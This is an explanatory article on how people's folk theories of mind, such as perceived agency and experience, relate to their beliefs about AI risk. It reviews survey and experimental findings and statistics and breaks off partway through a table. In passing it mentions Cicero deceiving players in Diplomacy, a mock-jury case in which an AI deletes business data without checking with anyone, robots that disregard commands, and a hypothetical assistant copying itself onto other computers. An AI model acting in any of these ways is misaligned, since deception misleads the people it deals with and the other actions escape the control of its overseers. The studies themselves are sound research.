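# Folk Theories of Mind as Predictors of Beliefs about AI Risk

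## Folk theories of mind and how psychologists test them

A folk theory of mind is the set of everyday, mostly unstated assumptions people use to decide what has a mind and how minds work. A small child who says the dog is barking because it wants to come in already relies on them. Psychologists have long studied how these assumptions shape people's thinking about other people, animals and the dead. More recently, some have asked whether they also shape beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI), including the belief that AI could do serious harm.

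Two people watching the same chatbot write a letter might describe it differently, one as a calculator that works with words and the other as a schemer that is only being polite for now. Quite possibly neither knows how the software works. Their disagreement may come partly from what they read, their politics, or how anxious they are in general. But it may also come partly from their folk theories of mind, which are their ideas about which things can have a mind and what having one makes a thing do. If so, someone who knew these theories could guess, better than chance, which of the two worries about AI.

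Philosophers usually call this everyday ability folk psychology. It lets someone explain that Anna opened the fridge because she wanted milk and thought there was some left. On the mainstream view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), the ability rests on a theory, in that people infer hidden beliefs and desires from general principles, much as scientists infer causes they cannot observe. Simulation theorists, the main opponents of this view, deny that the core of the ability rests on any theory. Researchers studying beliefs about AI don't need to settle this dispute, because they only need people's assumptions about minds to be stable enough to measure.

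Such assumptions can survive an education that contradicts them. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* cites a finding that expert biologists, when hurried, fall back on the intuition that plants are not alive, and a similar finding about physical scientists. Asking people what they believe can therefore miss the intuition, so psychologists often test for it indirectly.

Researchers who study software users give "folk theory" a different meaning. DeVito (2021) uses it for a lay idea of how an online platform works, which people use to decide what to do there. The interview study *First I "like" it, then I hide it* found ten such theories among 40 Facebook users, all about how the site chooses the posts it shows. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a similar "Theory of Machine", which covers what information a system uses and what it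 can and cannot do. For example, a user may suspect that Facebook ranks her cousin's posts low because she never clicks on them. This guess about an algorithm doesn't require her to think that it has a mind, or to have any view about minds.

### Three intuitions about minds

Mind perception means judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it does. A driver whose car won't start might say it has a mind of its own. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can think this way while knowing that real mental states might require a brain. Psychologists measure this tendency by asking people for ratings. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had visitors to a website compare thirteen characters in pairs, including a frog, a baby, God and a sociable robot. One question was whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.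 The answers fell along two dimensions, agency (the perceived capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the perceived capacity to feel).

Intuitive dualism is the tacit sense that the mind is separate from the body, whatever view a person states. A widow may be sure that thought stops when the brain does and still feel that her late husband knows she has sold the house. *Consciousness isn't "hard"* (Berent, 2024) distinguishes this bias from the philosophical doctrine of dualism, an explicit claim about what exists. Berent's test doesn't mention dualism. Participants rate, from 1 to 7, how likely a mental event is to show up in a brain scan. Someone who expects seeing a red rose to show up, but not knowing a fact, is treating knowledge as less bodily than sight.

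Psychological essentialism is the tendency to think that members of a category share a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are. For example, people might say that an adopted girl born into a family of violinists has music in her blood. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) describes four- and five-year-olds who expect a rabbit raised among monkeys from birth to prefer carrots to bananas, even though it has never met another rabbit. Gelman calls this inner nature a placeholder because people are convinced it exists, but few can say what it consists of. She also stresses that essentialism describes what people believe about categories, not how categories really work.

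### Capable, self-directed, dangerous

People's views of AI include at least three judgments: how capable it is, whether it has autonomy (the capacity to set and pursue its own goals without direction from anyone), and how harmful it is. Psychologists record the third on rating scales as perceived threat. These ratings measure respondents' beliefs and are not evidence of how large the actual risk is.

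A person can hold any one of these judgments without the other two. A mathematician might think that AI proves theorems she could not, but see it as a tool with no aims and no particular dangers. A lonely man might believe that his chatbot companion wants his company and picks its own topics, but think it is hopeless at most tasks and unable to hurt anyone. A nurse might think her hospital's diagnostic software is mindless and inaccurate, but fear that patients will die because the managers trust it.

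If the only question on a survey is "How worried are you about AI?", the nurse, who fears shoddy software, would give the same answer as someone who expects machines to rebel. Yet their ideas about what AI is have almost nothing in common. If an intuition raised only the fear of rebellion, its effect would look weaker on that survey than it is.

### Predicting across people

In the simplest sense, intuitions "predict" beliefs about AI if the two are correlated. Researchers test this by asking many people about both. In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and Ladak did this with forecasts about AI. Mind perception and anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things, were related to every forecast they examined.

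Psychologists usually measure correlation with r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose that belief in machine minds correlates with worry about AI at r = 0.3. People who are one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above the mean on belief will then average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on worry. Squaring r gives the proportion of variance that the two measures share, here 0.09, or 9%. A correlation of that size can matter in a population of millions, but it is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

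Gray and colleagues found that the more agency a character seemed to have, the more it seemed to deserve punishment for causing a death (r = 0.82, or 67% of variance shared). The correlation for experience was only 0.22, or about 5% of variance. But these are correlations between average ratings of thirteen characters, and averaging removes most of the individual variation that makes people hard to predict. There is therefore no reason to expect a correlation as high as 0.82 between individuals' intuitions about minds and their fears about AI.

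A correlation between seeing a mind in AI and fearing it doesn't show what causes what. Seeing a mind in AI might make people afraid of it, fear might lead them to look for a mind, or a taste for science fiction might contribute to both.

### Changing the belief

An experiment can show which way the influence runs by changing a belief and measuring what follows. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 254 American adults to read one of two descriptions of Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". In one, Corion can turn itself on at any time and drops its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other, Corion never acts independently and stays off until somebody turns it on. Participants then rated Corion's autonomy and mind, how harmful AI in general may be, and their support for bans on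 advanced AI. Because the groups were random, a reliable difference between their ratings must come from the descriptions.

The usual measure here is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who read about the independent Corion rated its autonomy 75 on average, while the other group rated it 12. The gap is 63 points and the spread within each group is about 20, so d is 3.2. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a 7-point one.

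A more intuitive reading of d is the chance that a random member of the treated group scores higher than a random member of the control group. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that chance is Φ(d/√2), the formula in Pearson's *Cohen's d effect size calculator*, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. With d = 0 the chance is 50%, a coin toss. With d = 0.3 it is about 58%. For the Corion experiment the formula gives these figures:

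| What people rated | d | Chance that a random reader of the autonomous version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 99% |
| Corion's mind | 1.47 | 85% |
| Harmfulness of AI in general | 0.28 | 58% |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 53% |

The description changed people's picture of Corion a great deal but their fear of AI only a little, which is a good reason to treat these judgments separately. In the bottom row, the estimated rise in perceived harm was about half a point on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.90. For support for bans, the plausible range ran from a drop of 0.24 to a rise of 0.71. These ranges overlap too much to safely conclude that autonomy raises fear but leaves policy views unchanged.

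The effect sizes d and r are on different scales. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.3 corresponds to an r of only about 0.15, or about 2% of variance explained.

Experiments of this kind change what people believe about one machine for only a few minutes. They show that telling people a machine is autonomous can raise fear, but not whether people who generally assume that machines have goals are also the ones who fear them. Only a correlation across people can answer that, so researchers need both methods.

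### Mediated paths

A third sense of "predict" concerns the route by which an effect travels. Perhaps a story about an independent machine leads people to see a mind in it, and seeing a mind is what frightens them. Perceived mind would then be the mediator, the step between cause and outcome. Kenny calls the whole effect of the cause on the outcome the total effect, and writes it c. In the simplest linear model it splits into two parts:

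c = c′ + a × b

Here a is the effect of the story on perceived mind, b is the effect of perceived mind on fear with the story held constant, and c′ is the story's effect on fear by other routes. Suppose the story raises perceived mind by 20 points, and each point adds 0.01 to fear on a seven-point scale. The mediated effect is then 0.2. If the total effect is 0.5, c′ is the remaining 0.3.

The estimate of b is the weakest part of the analysis because participants were randomly assigned to stories, but not to seeing a mind in the machine. A lifelong fan of robot films may see more mind and feel more fear than other readers of the same story, and the analysis will attribute that extra fear to seeing more mind. *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* (Rohrer, Hünermund and Arslan, 2022) explains that redrawing the arrows and comparing how well each version fits the data does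 not solve this problem, because fit cannot show which model is right.

A stronger approach is to manipulate the mediator as well. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues studied whether robots that seem to have agency make people see agency as a less important part of being human. They suspected that this happens because people feel that such robots threaten what makes humans distinctive. They measured this sense of threat in one of their three experiments and manipulated it in another. If the threat explains the effect, manipulating it alone should change how important people think agency is to being human.

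### When one questionnaire measures both

Most correlational studies ask the same person about minds and about danger on one form, in one sitting. Some people tick "agree" whatever the statement. Some are in a bad mood. Others remember having just said that AI has goals of its own and try to keep their next answer consistent with that. All of these make the two sets of answers correlate even when the underlying beliefs are unrelated. Psychologists call this common method bias.

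*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across seven reviews of earlier data, the method of measurement accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in answers. It also reports that correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when one person rated both things as when different people did. If the same ratio held for beliefs about AI, an r of 0.3 from one questionnaire would shrink to between 0.12 and 0.19, and the shared variance would fall from 9% to between 1% and 4%.

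That is probably too harsh. The ratios come from organizational research, where a manager and an employee can both rate the employee's work, and the two may disagree simply because they have seen different things. Nobody else can report how worried a person is about AI. Researchers can instead ask about minds one week and about danger another, but in the workplace data a delay mattered much less than a second rater. Same-day correlations were between 0.94 and 1.44 times the size of those with a delay. Podsakoff and colleagues note that using the same method for both measures can also shrink a correlation. Spector went further in *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006), arguing that the idea of automatic inflation had become an urban legend. It seems fair to treat a modest correlation from a single questionnaire as more likely too high than too low, though we don't know by how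 much.

This problem largely doesn't affect the Corion experiment's main comparisons, because random assignment spreads people who habitually agree evenly across both groups. It would affect a mediation analysis of the same data, because b is estimated by comparing people's answers to one set of questions with their answers to another set on the same form.

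## Which mental capacities people attribute to AI

People rarely attribute every mental capacity to a machine. Someone may be sure that a satnav plans routes but find it absurd that a long drive could bore it. Whether people fear AI may depend on which mental capacities they attribute to it, as well as how many. Psychologists have classified these capacities in different ways, and the classification used affects how ratings of AI should be interpreted.

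### Agency and experience

Gray and colleagues identified agency and experience only after collecting their data. They wrote a separate survey for each of 18 mental capacities. Each person who took the hunger survey saw all 78 possible pairs of the thirteen characters and judged which character in each pair was more capable of feeling hungry. The researchers averaged the answers to give each character a hunger score, and did the same for pain, planning and the other capacities. They then looked for capacities on which the characters ranked in a similar order.

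Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a dimension called experience. The other seven, including self-control, memory and planning, formed one called agency. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the scores and agency for 8%. Some capacities fit both dimensions. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, list each capacity's loading on each dimension, which works like a correlation. Self-control loads 0.97 on agency and 0.18 on experience, but thought loads almost equally on both, at 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience.

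Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that respondents rated the agency of Kismet, the robot among the characters, between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of a dead person's. The agency rating is high for a robot that babbled, and the description respondents read may partly explain it. The description mentioned no plans or goals, but it presented Kismet as picking up social signals and responding with gaze, posture and facial expression. Both communication and recognizing emotions count towards agency.

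Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. This is weak evidence of a political divide, because the researchers made 234 such comparisons between groups. They found 23 significant differences, and about 12 would be expected by chance.

### Body, heart and mind

In the 2007 study, most respondents judged a single capacity. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that such judgments show how people compare beings, not how they think mental capacities fit together. One group can rank beings by their capacity for joy in the same order as another group ranks them by their capacity for pain, even if nobody in either group thinks the two capacities are connected.

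Weisman and colleagues asked participants to rate characters from 0 to 6 on 40 capacities. In the first two studies, 405 and 406 American adults each rated either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what these can do. If the people who grant a robot pride also grant it guilt, they probably see pride and guilt as related. In a third study participants rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and in a fourth 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. All four studies produced the same three groups of capacities, which the researchers linked to the body, the heart and the mind.

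| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling pain | Experience | Body |
| Feeling pride | Experience | Heart |
| Telling right from wrong | Agency | Heart |
| Self-control | Agency | Heart |
| Remembering things | Agency | Mind |
| Working toward a goal | Agency | Mind |
| Having free will | Not asked | Body |
| Having intentions | Not asked | Spread over all three |

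Free will fell into the same group as hunger and pain, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that in everyday speech the term means something like starting to move without an outside cause, as animals do.

Weisman and colleagues found agency and experience again when they repeated the 2007 procedure, so the newer result does not refute the older one. They suggest that people use one scheme to compare beings and another to think about the parts of a mind. Both schemes retain some of the contrast between feeling and thinking. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, American adults judging infants and children also separated bodily sensation from cognition and control.

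The three-part model matters for AI mainly because it separates different kinds of agency. Someone might think that a chatbot works toward goals but has no conscience to hold it back and no will of its own. A single agency score averages these opinions, while the three-part model keeps them separate. The model also separates different kinds of experience. Participants readily agreed that robots can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences of a sort, but mostly denied that robots have free will or a sense of right and wrong.

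### Fourteen kinds of AI

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 American adults, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, about 14 AIs and 12 other entities, including a rock, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each participant saw a random half of the list, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity. Two questions, answered from 0 to 100, measured agency: how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more questions, about pain and pleasure, measured experience.

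Participants rated every AI higher on agency than on experience. Average agency ratings ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy. A rock got 4 and an adult human 94. The game-playing program AlphaZero, the humanoid robot Sophia and Tesla's self-driving car were also near the top of the AI range. Siri, Alexa, the image generator DALL-E and the vacuum cleaner Roomba were near the bottom, and ChatGPT was in between. The program AgentGPT got about the same agency rating as a chicken, although participants had read that it achieves complex goals autonomously.

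Average ratings for experience ranged only from 5 for Roomba to 17 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's rating did not differ significantly from the rock's. Jennie was rated lowest on agency but highest on experience, so these ratings don't place the machines in a single order from less to more mind.

The agency score averages planning and self-control, which the body, heart and mind model places in separate groups, with planning under mind and self-control under heart. Film robots often pursue a goal relentlessly and without restraint. A viewer who rated such a robot 100 for planning and 0 for self-control would give it an agency score of 50, the same as a machine rated middling on both. Researchers looking for a link between perceived agency and fear could therefore miss it.

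People who attribute planning to something also tend to attribute self-control to it, but perhaps less so when they have only AI in mind. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American adults the same four questions about the generative AI they use in daily life. The reliability of the agency score, which reflects how well its two questions agree, was 0.60, against 0.92 for experience. For two questions that correlate at r, reliability is 2r/(1 + r), so planning and self-control correlated at about 0.43, and pain and pleasure at about 0.85. In the study by Ladak and colleagues the reliability of agency was 0.83, but that study's list included both rocks and people, and almost any two such questions will agree across so wide a range.

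### Newer ratings of language models

In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, 66% of people rated the AI they use zero for both pain and pleasure. They had just acted as mock jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm such as lost business data. The correlation between the agency jurors saw in everyday AI and the fault they assigned to the AI in the case was only 0.12, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.25. The 2007 study found a much higher correlation of 0.82 between agency and deserved punishment, but it asked a different question and correlated averages.

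Two other studies used seven-point scales. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), passers-by recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI rated language models on 40 capacities in November 2024. The answers again fell into three groups, labelled cognitive, emotional and physiological, with averages of 4.60, 1.75 and 1.12, where 1 is the lowest possible answer. Some participants had first watched a video that raised their ratings, so these averages are slightly higher than they would have been without it.

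The table converts all these averages to a scale on which 0 is the lowest possible answer and 100 the highest.

| Study | What people rated | Thinking and acting | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladak and colleagues | 14 AIs, by name | 22 to 39 | 5 to 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models | 60 (cognitive) | 13 (emotional), 2 (physiological) |
| Banks and Li | AI in general | 54 | 22 |

The order is the same everywhere, but the levels in the third column vary widely, probably in large part because different capacities were measured. Most people will grant that a language model does computations and remembers things, which are two of the cognitive items, but they are less willing to grant that it has self-control. The samples and answer scales also differed, so these figures can't show that people now see more agency in AI than they used to.

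In these data, "having intentions" and "having free will" grouped with the emotional capacities, while reasoning, knowing and remembering grouped with the cognitive ones. This split may matter more for beliefs about risk than any of the averages. It seems that a person can rate a language model highly as a reasoner without crediting it with any intentions. If fear of AI depends on thinking that it has aims of its own, a general score for how well it thinks may predict that fear poorly.

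Other surveys seem to find that people attribute far more feeling to AI. Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 US residents, and 67% of them attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet in a national survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, only 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient. The question format partly explains the difference. The 67% includes everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on a graded scale, even people who would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

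These attributions also vary with how much people use AI and how lonely they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that more frequent users in Colombatto and Fleming's study attributed more mental capacity to ChatGPT. Jacobs, in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that lonelier people attributed more experience, but not more agency, to language models, and that this pattern depended on how much they had used the models before. Loneliness or heavy use could therefore contribute to a correlation between perceived experience and fear of AI.

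### Belief or manner of speaking

People who give a machine high ratings for mental capacities may believe it has them, or may just find mental terms a handy way to describe what it does. For example, a driver who says his car has a mind of its own, and doesn't mean it literally, might still tick "somewhat agree" on a questionnaire about machine minds.

In a pilot study reported in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish-speaking adults whether robots really have thoughts and intentions. For today's robots, 71% thought they don't (anti-realists), 24% didn't know (agnostics) and 5% thought they do (realists). Asked whether robots could ever have thoughts and intentions, 52% were anti-realists, 30% agnostics and 18% realists. People answering a survey question that mentions only "AI" have to decide whether it means the chatbot on their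 phone or something decades away, and this may change their answers.

Thellman and colleagues also distinguish belief, an involuntary sense that something is true, from acceptance, a decision to treat something as true for some purpose. A barrister, for example, may accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial. When people notice an inconsistency, they revise acceptances more readily than beliefs. To test which of the two participants held, the researchers had them consider 15 claims, such as that thinking requires a nervous system, and then asked them again for their position on robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before, which weakly suggests belief. The exercise was short, and some people may simply have repeated what they had said a few minutes earlier.

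Banks and Li review evidence that people may treat a machine as having a mind while they are dealing with it, but deny that it has one when asked. The mock jurors' explanations also reveal differences that a fault rating alone does not capture. Of two jurors who blamed an AI system for deleting business data, only one described it as something that should have asked first. That juror gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". The other gave it 35% and added that it could delete the data only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

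Anti-realists treat "it wants to win" as shorthand for how a program behaves, while realists believe the program really wants to win. Both may predict the same behavior and find it equally alarming. Thellman and colleagues did not ask about danger, so their results don't show whether realists worry more.

### Expecting to meet an agent

People may also see a mind partly because they expect one. In *Agency detection in predictive minds*, Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019) sent participants through a virtual forest to look for other beings, though there were none. They told some participants the chance of meeting one was 5% and others 95%, as Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*. The 95% group reported many more beings. Mist also increased false reports, but by much less.

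One explanation is that the brain combines what it expects with what it senses, roughly in line with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if someone is there than if no one is. Suppose a rustle is three times as likely when someone is there. If a walker starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that someone is there, the rustle raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. If a walker starts at 95%, the odds rise from 19:1 to 57:1, or about 98%. Only the second walker is likely to report a being, though both heard the same sound. The vaguer the evidence, the closer the ratio is to 1 and the more the conclusion depends on the starting expectation.

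Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested whether expectations affect how readily people report seeing a person. Their 74 participants watched moving dots that sometimes formed a walking figure. The researchers told some that a walker would appear in 75% of the displays and others that it would appear in 25%, when the true figure was 50%. The group that expected more walkers was more inclined to report one, and the gap grew from d = 0.79 with the least visual noise to d = 1.55 with the most. The 26 people who guessed the study's purpose early on showed almost no effect, which counts against the possibility that participants were just obliging the researchers, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

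When people detect agents that aren't there, fear seems to matter less than expectation. In Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen's *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (2024), 199 people explored a foggy virtual forest after reading that its inhabitants were either hostile or neutral, with the expected number held constant. The hostile description did not produce more false detections. Earlier experiments had been split on whether threat increases them. This experiment does not support the idea that fear of AI leads people to look for a mind in it, although fear might still do so.

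Reinecke and colleagues extend the forest result to chatbots by analogy, without new data. They compare public debate about whether language models are tools or agents to the mist, and a user who expects a mind may ask questions whose answers seem to confirm it. The analogy is reasonable but loose. The forest was certainly empty, while people still dispute what is inside a language model. Spotting a figure in mist is also quicker and simpler than deciding whether a conversation partner has intentions.

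Banks and Li came closer to testing the idea on AI. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with the same AI companion, "Jackie", after reading either that it had a "deep mind and emotion" or that it had neither. The first description made people somewhat less skeptical of Jackie's potential to feel present and in step with them, but not of its potential to inspire or improve them. Expectations therefore had some effect on how people judged an AI as company, but the experiment doesn't show that people who expect an agent see more planning or skill in the same conversation.

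### Why "can plan" does not mean "competent"

Questions about agency concern whether, or how far, something has a capacity such as planning, not how good the results are. A toddler who pushes a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits is planning and pursuing a goal, even though she could not plan something as complex as a wedding.

People seem to distinguish an AI's agency from its skill. Participants in the study by Ladak and colleagues read that AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi better than the best humans, yet they rated its agency about the same as a chicken's, lower than an ant's and far lower than a human's. They may have been thinking of how narrow its goals are, or of the fact that people set them. Skill probably still counts for something, since Ladak and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and Cicero scored highest among the AIs because of their strategic ability.

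Trust in a system's answers can also vary independently of the mental capacities people attribute to it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw language models presented as companions attributed more mental capacities to them than people who saw them presented as tools, but trusted their outputs less (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's competence independently of its warmth and empathy, over more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people.

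A low agency rating is therefore poor evidence that someone underestimates AI. A mathematician who sees AI as a brilliant tool might give it 10 out of 100 for making plans. To learn how capable she thinks it is, researchers would have to ask about tasks, such as whether it could find the flaw in a contract or finish a week's programming without help. Even then, her expectations might affect her answer. Someone who expects an agent may see a successful piece of work as a plan carried out, while someone who expects a text predictor may see the same work as a lucky guess. The experiments with forests and dots suggest this, but they did not test judgments of skill.

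## How perceived autonomy and feeling change perceived threat

Fictional machines with a will of their own usually have feelings too. In the film *Her*, the operating system Samantha falls in love with her owner and later leaves him. A viewer who finds her unsettling may be reacting to her emotions, her independence or both. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the effects of emotion and independence in four experiments about Corion, an imaginary assistant, with a total of 2,702 American adults.

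### Corion with feelings

Every participant read that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information, and then read one of two matched lists of seven facts. The first experiment varied Corion's autonomy. The second, with 256 new participants, varied its sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In one version of the sentience list, Corion has moods ranging from mild irritation to intense excitement and takes intense pleasure in a cool breeze. In the other, the breeze cools the room but Corion feels nothing.

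Participants next received an account of a bad day at work, in which Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop working. They then rated Corion's autonomy (for example, how far it can decide its own goals), its sentience (how much it can feel pain) and its mind (on a scale that mixed thinking with feeling). One of the three statements about harm was that robots and AIs may harm future generations.

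Reading that Corion has feelings raised its perceived mind by d = 2.14, compared with 1.47 for autonomy in the first experiment. It raised perceived harm by 0.32, compared with 0.28 for autonomy. It also raised support for bans on advanced AI by 0.30, while autonomy had no detectable effect on that support. Based on these two experiments alone, people seem to find a machine with feelings at least as threatening as an autonomous one.

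However, participants also rated the Corion with feelings 37 points higher on autonomy than the unfeeling Corion (d = 1.64), although the list described only its senses and emotions. People seem to assume that something that enjoys an experience will also seek it out. In a pilot study, people had ranked free will among the main features of sentience, along with emotions and self-awareness. Weisman and colleagues similarly found that free will falls into the same group as hunger and pain.

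Some of the fear in the second experiment may therefore have been fear of autonomy. In the first experiment, a 63-point rise in perceived autonomy went with a 0.48 rise in perceived harm. At that rate, a 37-point rise would add about 0.28, roughly half of the 0.53 that sentience added. This estimate is rough because it assumes a linear relationship, and it can't separate the effects of autonomy and sentience because the autonomous Corion also seemed more sentient (d = 1.30).

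### Feeling without independence

The third and fourth experiments crossed the two lists, so each participant read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The Corion that was only sentient could enjoy the breeze but never turn itself on. In the third experiment, the lists were labeled "autonomy" and "sentience". The fourth dropped the labels, in case they conflicted with what people already took the words to mean, and roughly doubled the sample.

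Pauketat and colleagues report the results of the crossed experiments as F ratios, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. With groups of nearly equal size, the absolute value of d is about 2√(F/df), where df in these experiments is the number of participants minus four.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (d) | Effect of sentience on perceived harm (d) |
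|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.02 in size (not significant) |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.06 in size (not significant) |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in both crossed experiments, and sentience had no reliable effect in either. But autonomy's effect was tiny in the fourth experiment, which was the largest. A random reader of the autonomous version had about a 53% chance of scoring higher on perceived harm than a random reader of the other version. Each estimate in that experiment has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so its results alone can't establish that autonomy raises perceived harm more than sentience does. Most of the evidence for a difference comes from the third experiment.

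Sentience stopped frightening people after the second experiment, and Pauketat and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that ChatGPT had come out by the third experiment and the news about AI had changed. The other is that people may fear a sentient machine mainly because they assume it is autonomous, and in the crossed experiments they read whether it was. The second explanation fits the other ratings better, because the sentience list raised perceived autonomy by only about 0.4 in the crossed experiments, compared with 1.64 before. Repeating the second experiment today would help to decide between the explanations, because participants would again read about feelings alone.

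Sentience affected support for bans even less consistently. It raised support in the second experiment, lowered it slightly in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

A meta-analysis of all four experiments found a larger average effect for sentience (d = 0.90) than for autonomy (d = 0.70). This doesn't contradict the results for fear, because only six of the 42 averaged effects concern perceived harm. The rest include ratings of Corion's mind and of how well people should treat AIs, and sentience raised both more than autonomy did.

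### Why fear moves so little

In the first experiment, autonomy's effect on perceived mind was about five times its effect on perceived harm, measured in d. The main reason is probably that participants rated the mind of Corion but the harmfulness of robots and AIs in general, and they learned little about other robots and AIs by reading about Corion. The effect on perceived harm might have been much larger if they had rated how dangerous Corion itself was.

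Corion also does nothing alarming. When left to itself, it reads about wind and heat. It then suffers under an unfair boss, which may well make readers feel sorry for it. They would probably have been more frightened if it had used its freedom to copy itself onto other computers, even if they had rated its autonomy the same.

Ratings of Corion's mind are also unusually easy to change, because nobody has an opinion of Corion before the experiment and the list nearly states the answers. If people read that it acts "completely independently from others in the world" and then give it a high score for autonomy, the score partly shows that they read the description. Opinions about whether AI will harm future generations are harder to change with a page of text because they come from years of news, films and experience at work.

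Part of the gap between the effects on perceived mind and perceived harm comes from measuring them in d. Autonomy moved perceived mind by about 28% of the length of its scale and perceived harm by 8%, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio is larger in d because d divides each effect by the spread of responses, and people disagreed more about harm than about Corion's mind.

An average rise of 0.48 could mean that nearly everyone became slightly more worried, or that one reader in six moved three points up the scale and the rest didn't move at all. In the second case, only a minority would be treating autonomy as a sign of danger.

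### Disobedience and conflicting interests

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that researchers use "autonomy" to mean several things. People who hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot may dislike having less control over it or find its intelligence threatening. Corion's autonomy is mostly a freedom to start things, and people may worry more about a freedom to refuse.

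In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), participants in the United States watched a video of robots that either could disregard human commands or could only follow them. People who saw the robots that could disregard commands thought robots in general were a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human distinctiveness. They were also more opposed to robotics research. By contrast, Corion's autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans. Disobedience might explain the difference, since an assistant can read about the weather without defying anyone. But the studies also differed in other ways, including the use of video and the policy participants were asked about.

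Whose interests an AI serves may matter as much as how autonomous it is. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, studied autonomy and what they call interdependence, the degree to which an AI's interests match those of its users. Their main outcome was belief in conspiracy theories about AI, for example that governments and corporations use it to monitor people constantly, or that AI itself gathers information to control humanity. They also asked how much AI made people worry that something bad would happen to society, which is closer to perceived threat.

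In a survey of 300 Americans, those who thought AI was more autonomous also believed more of the conspiracy theories (r = 0.32) and worried more about society (r = 0.28). Those who thought AI's interests matched people's believed fewer of the theories (r = −0.19) and worried less (r = −0.28). All the answers came from one questionnaire, so these correlations may be somewhat too high.

Three experiments followed. First, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, the recommendation system of a shopping app. It either needed instructions from users or did not, and it served either the users or the app's developers. Another 400 read about ChatBanker, a bank's chat assistant that served either the customers or the bank. Finally, 400 people in the United States and 397 in China read a revised version of the ShopWise text. The averages that Zhao and colleagues report give these effect sizes:

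| Experiment | Autonomy: worry about society | Autonomy: conspiracy beliefs | Conflicting interests: worry about society | Conflicting interests: conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, United States | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| ChatBanker, United States | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| ShopWise, United States and China | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

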